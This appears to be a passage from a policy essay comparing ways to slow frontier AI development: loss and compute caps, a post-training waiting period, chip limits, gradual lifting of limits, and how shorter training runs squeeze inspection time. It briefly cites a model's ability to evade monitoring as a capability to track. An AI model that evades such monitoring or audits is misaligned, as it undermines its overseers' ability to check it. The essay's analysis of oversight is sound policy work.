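Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because an imperfect limit would slow development and could be improved later. They would also restrict research on pretraining methods. Otherwise, the limit would create an overhang of unused methods, which others might steal. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic has the same concern. Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would fix the proposal's largest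 weakness, although developers can tune models to capability tests too.

### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that AI is improving too fast for work on preventing its risks to keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable and proposes laws, including a speed limit on AI that builds better AI.

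After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it for its own AI research. Amodei calls this a "control rod", like the ones that slow a nuclear reactor. The wait is also a small version of Bostrom's pause before berthing, because safety teams can study the finished system before it speeds up work on its successor.

Nearly everything else keeps growing under the rule. Chips keep arriving, and researchers keep looking for better methods with the previous model, which is usually only a little worse. If research is 1.3 times as fast with the new model as with the old one, 60 days with the old model achieve as much as 46 days with the new one, so the company loses about two weeks of progress by waiting.

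In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) add a 60-day wait after each new AI model to the AI Futures Project's model of AI-driven research. The waits delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. This result depends on the project's forecast of how quickly AI will speed up research. A simpler and more convincing reason to expect a short delay is that each wait only deprives researchers of the new model's advantage over the previous one.

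Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. In the same model, that delays superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations remain, so even if each wait held up development for the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic is also postponing its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. If methods keep improving at the threefold rate and pretraining takes three months, the model will be about four weeks late.

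### Limiting chips, and lifting a limit gradually

A limit on chip supply works more slowly than the others because developers keep the chips they have. They can train for longer on those chips, or move some from serving customers to training. Research on methods also continues, though probably more slowly, because researchers get no additional chips for experiments. The advantage of this limit is that developers have no stockpile of new chips when it ends.

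| What the limit covers | What keeps growing | What developers could use at once when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per run, fixed cap | methods, data, chips | larger runs |
| Compute per run, cap falling each year | methods, data, chips | larger runs with better methods |
| Pretraining loss | reinforcement learning, methods, chips | better pretraining |
| Use of the newest model in research | chips, and methods found with the older model | the newest model |
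| Chip supply | methods, more slowly | methods that need more compute than before |

Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI builds up potential for faster progress later, and that lifting the limits gradually can keep that progress from coming all at once. After the one-year halt in large runs described earlier, developers without a limit could use about 7.5 times as much effective compute as before the halt, and that amount would start growing 15-fold a year again. But if the limit also rises 15-fold a year, the gap never closes, and a developer that cheats after three years gains as much as one that cheats on the first day.

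Regulators would have to let effective compute grow about 41-fold a year to close the gap over two years, or 112-fold to close it in one. They would have to choose between a fast catch-up and a permanent temptation to cheat. They could avoid much of this problem by limiting chips and research during the pause, which would keep the gap small.

### Why shorter runs leave less time to act

Faster progress shortens the best training run, which gives inspectors less time to find a problem before the model is finished. Suppose they copy the model halfway through training and need four weeks to test it and reach a decision. By the time they decide, an 8.6-month run is 61% complete and a three-month run is 81% complete. A 33-day run like Trinity Large's would have ended a week and a half before the decision.

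Safety teams have the same difficulty between models. If a dangerous flaw takes six months to understand and fix, a developer doing 8.6-month training runs back to back has the fix before it finishes its next model. With 4.3-month runs, it has finished one more model and is well into training another by the time the fix is ready.

Inspectors could schedule checks by the amount of computation used instead of by the calendar. Barnett describes a version in which a developer gets a compute budget that is renewed only after an audit. If a run needed ten budgets and stopped for three days at each of the nine audits between them, the audits would add 27 days. That would lengthen an 8.6-month run by a tenth but a 33-day run by more than four fifths, so developers with the shortest runs would object most.

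Evaluators who already work inside a company, as Amodei proposes and Anthropic has begun to allow, could start testing without first arranging access. A fixed wait after training also gives them the same number of days no matter how short the run was. A 60-day wait would give them nearly twice as long to study a model like Trinity Large as its developer spent pretraining it.
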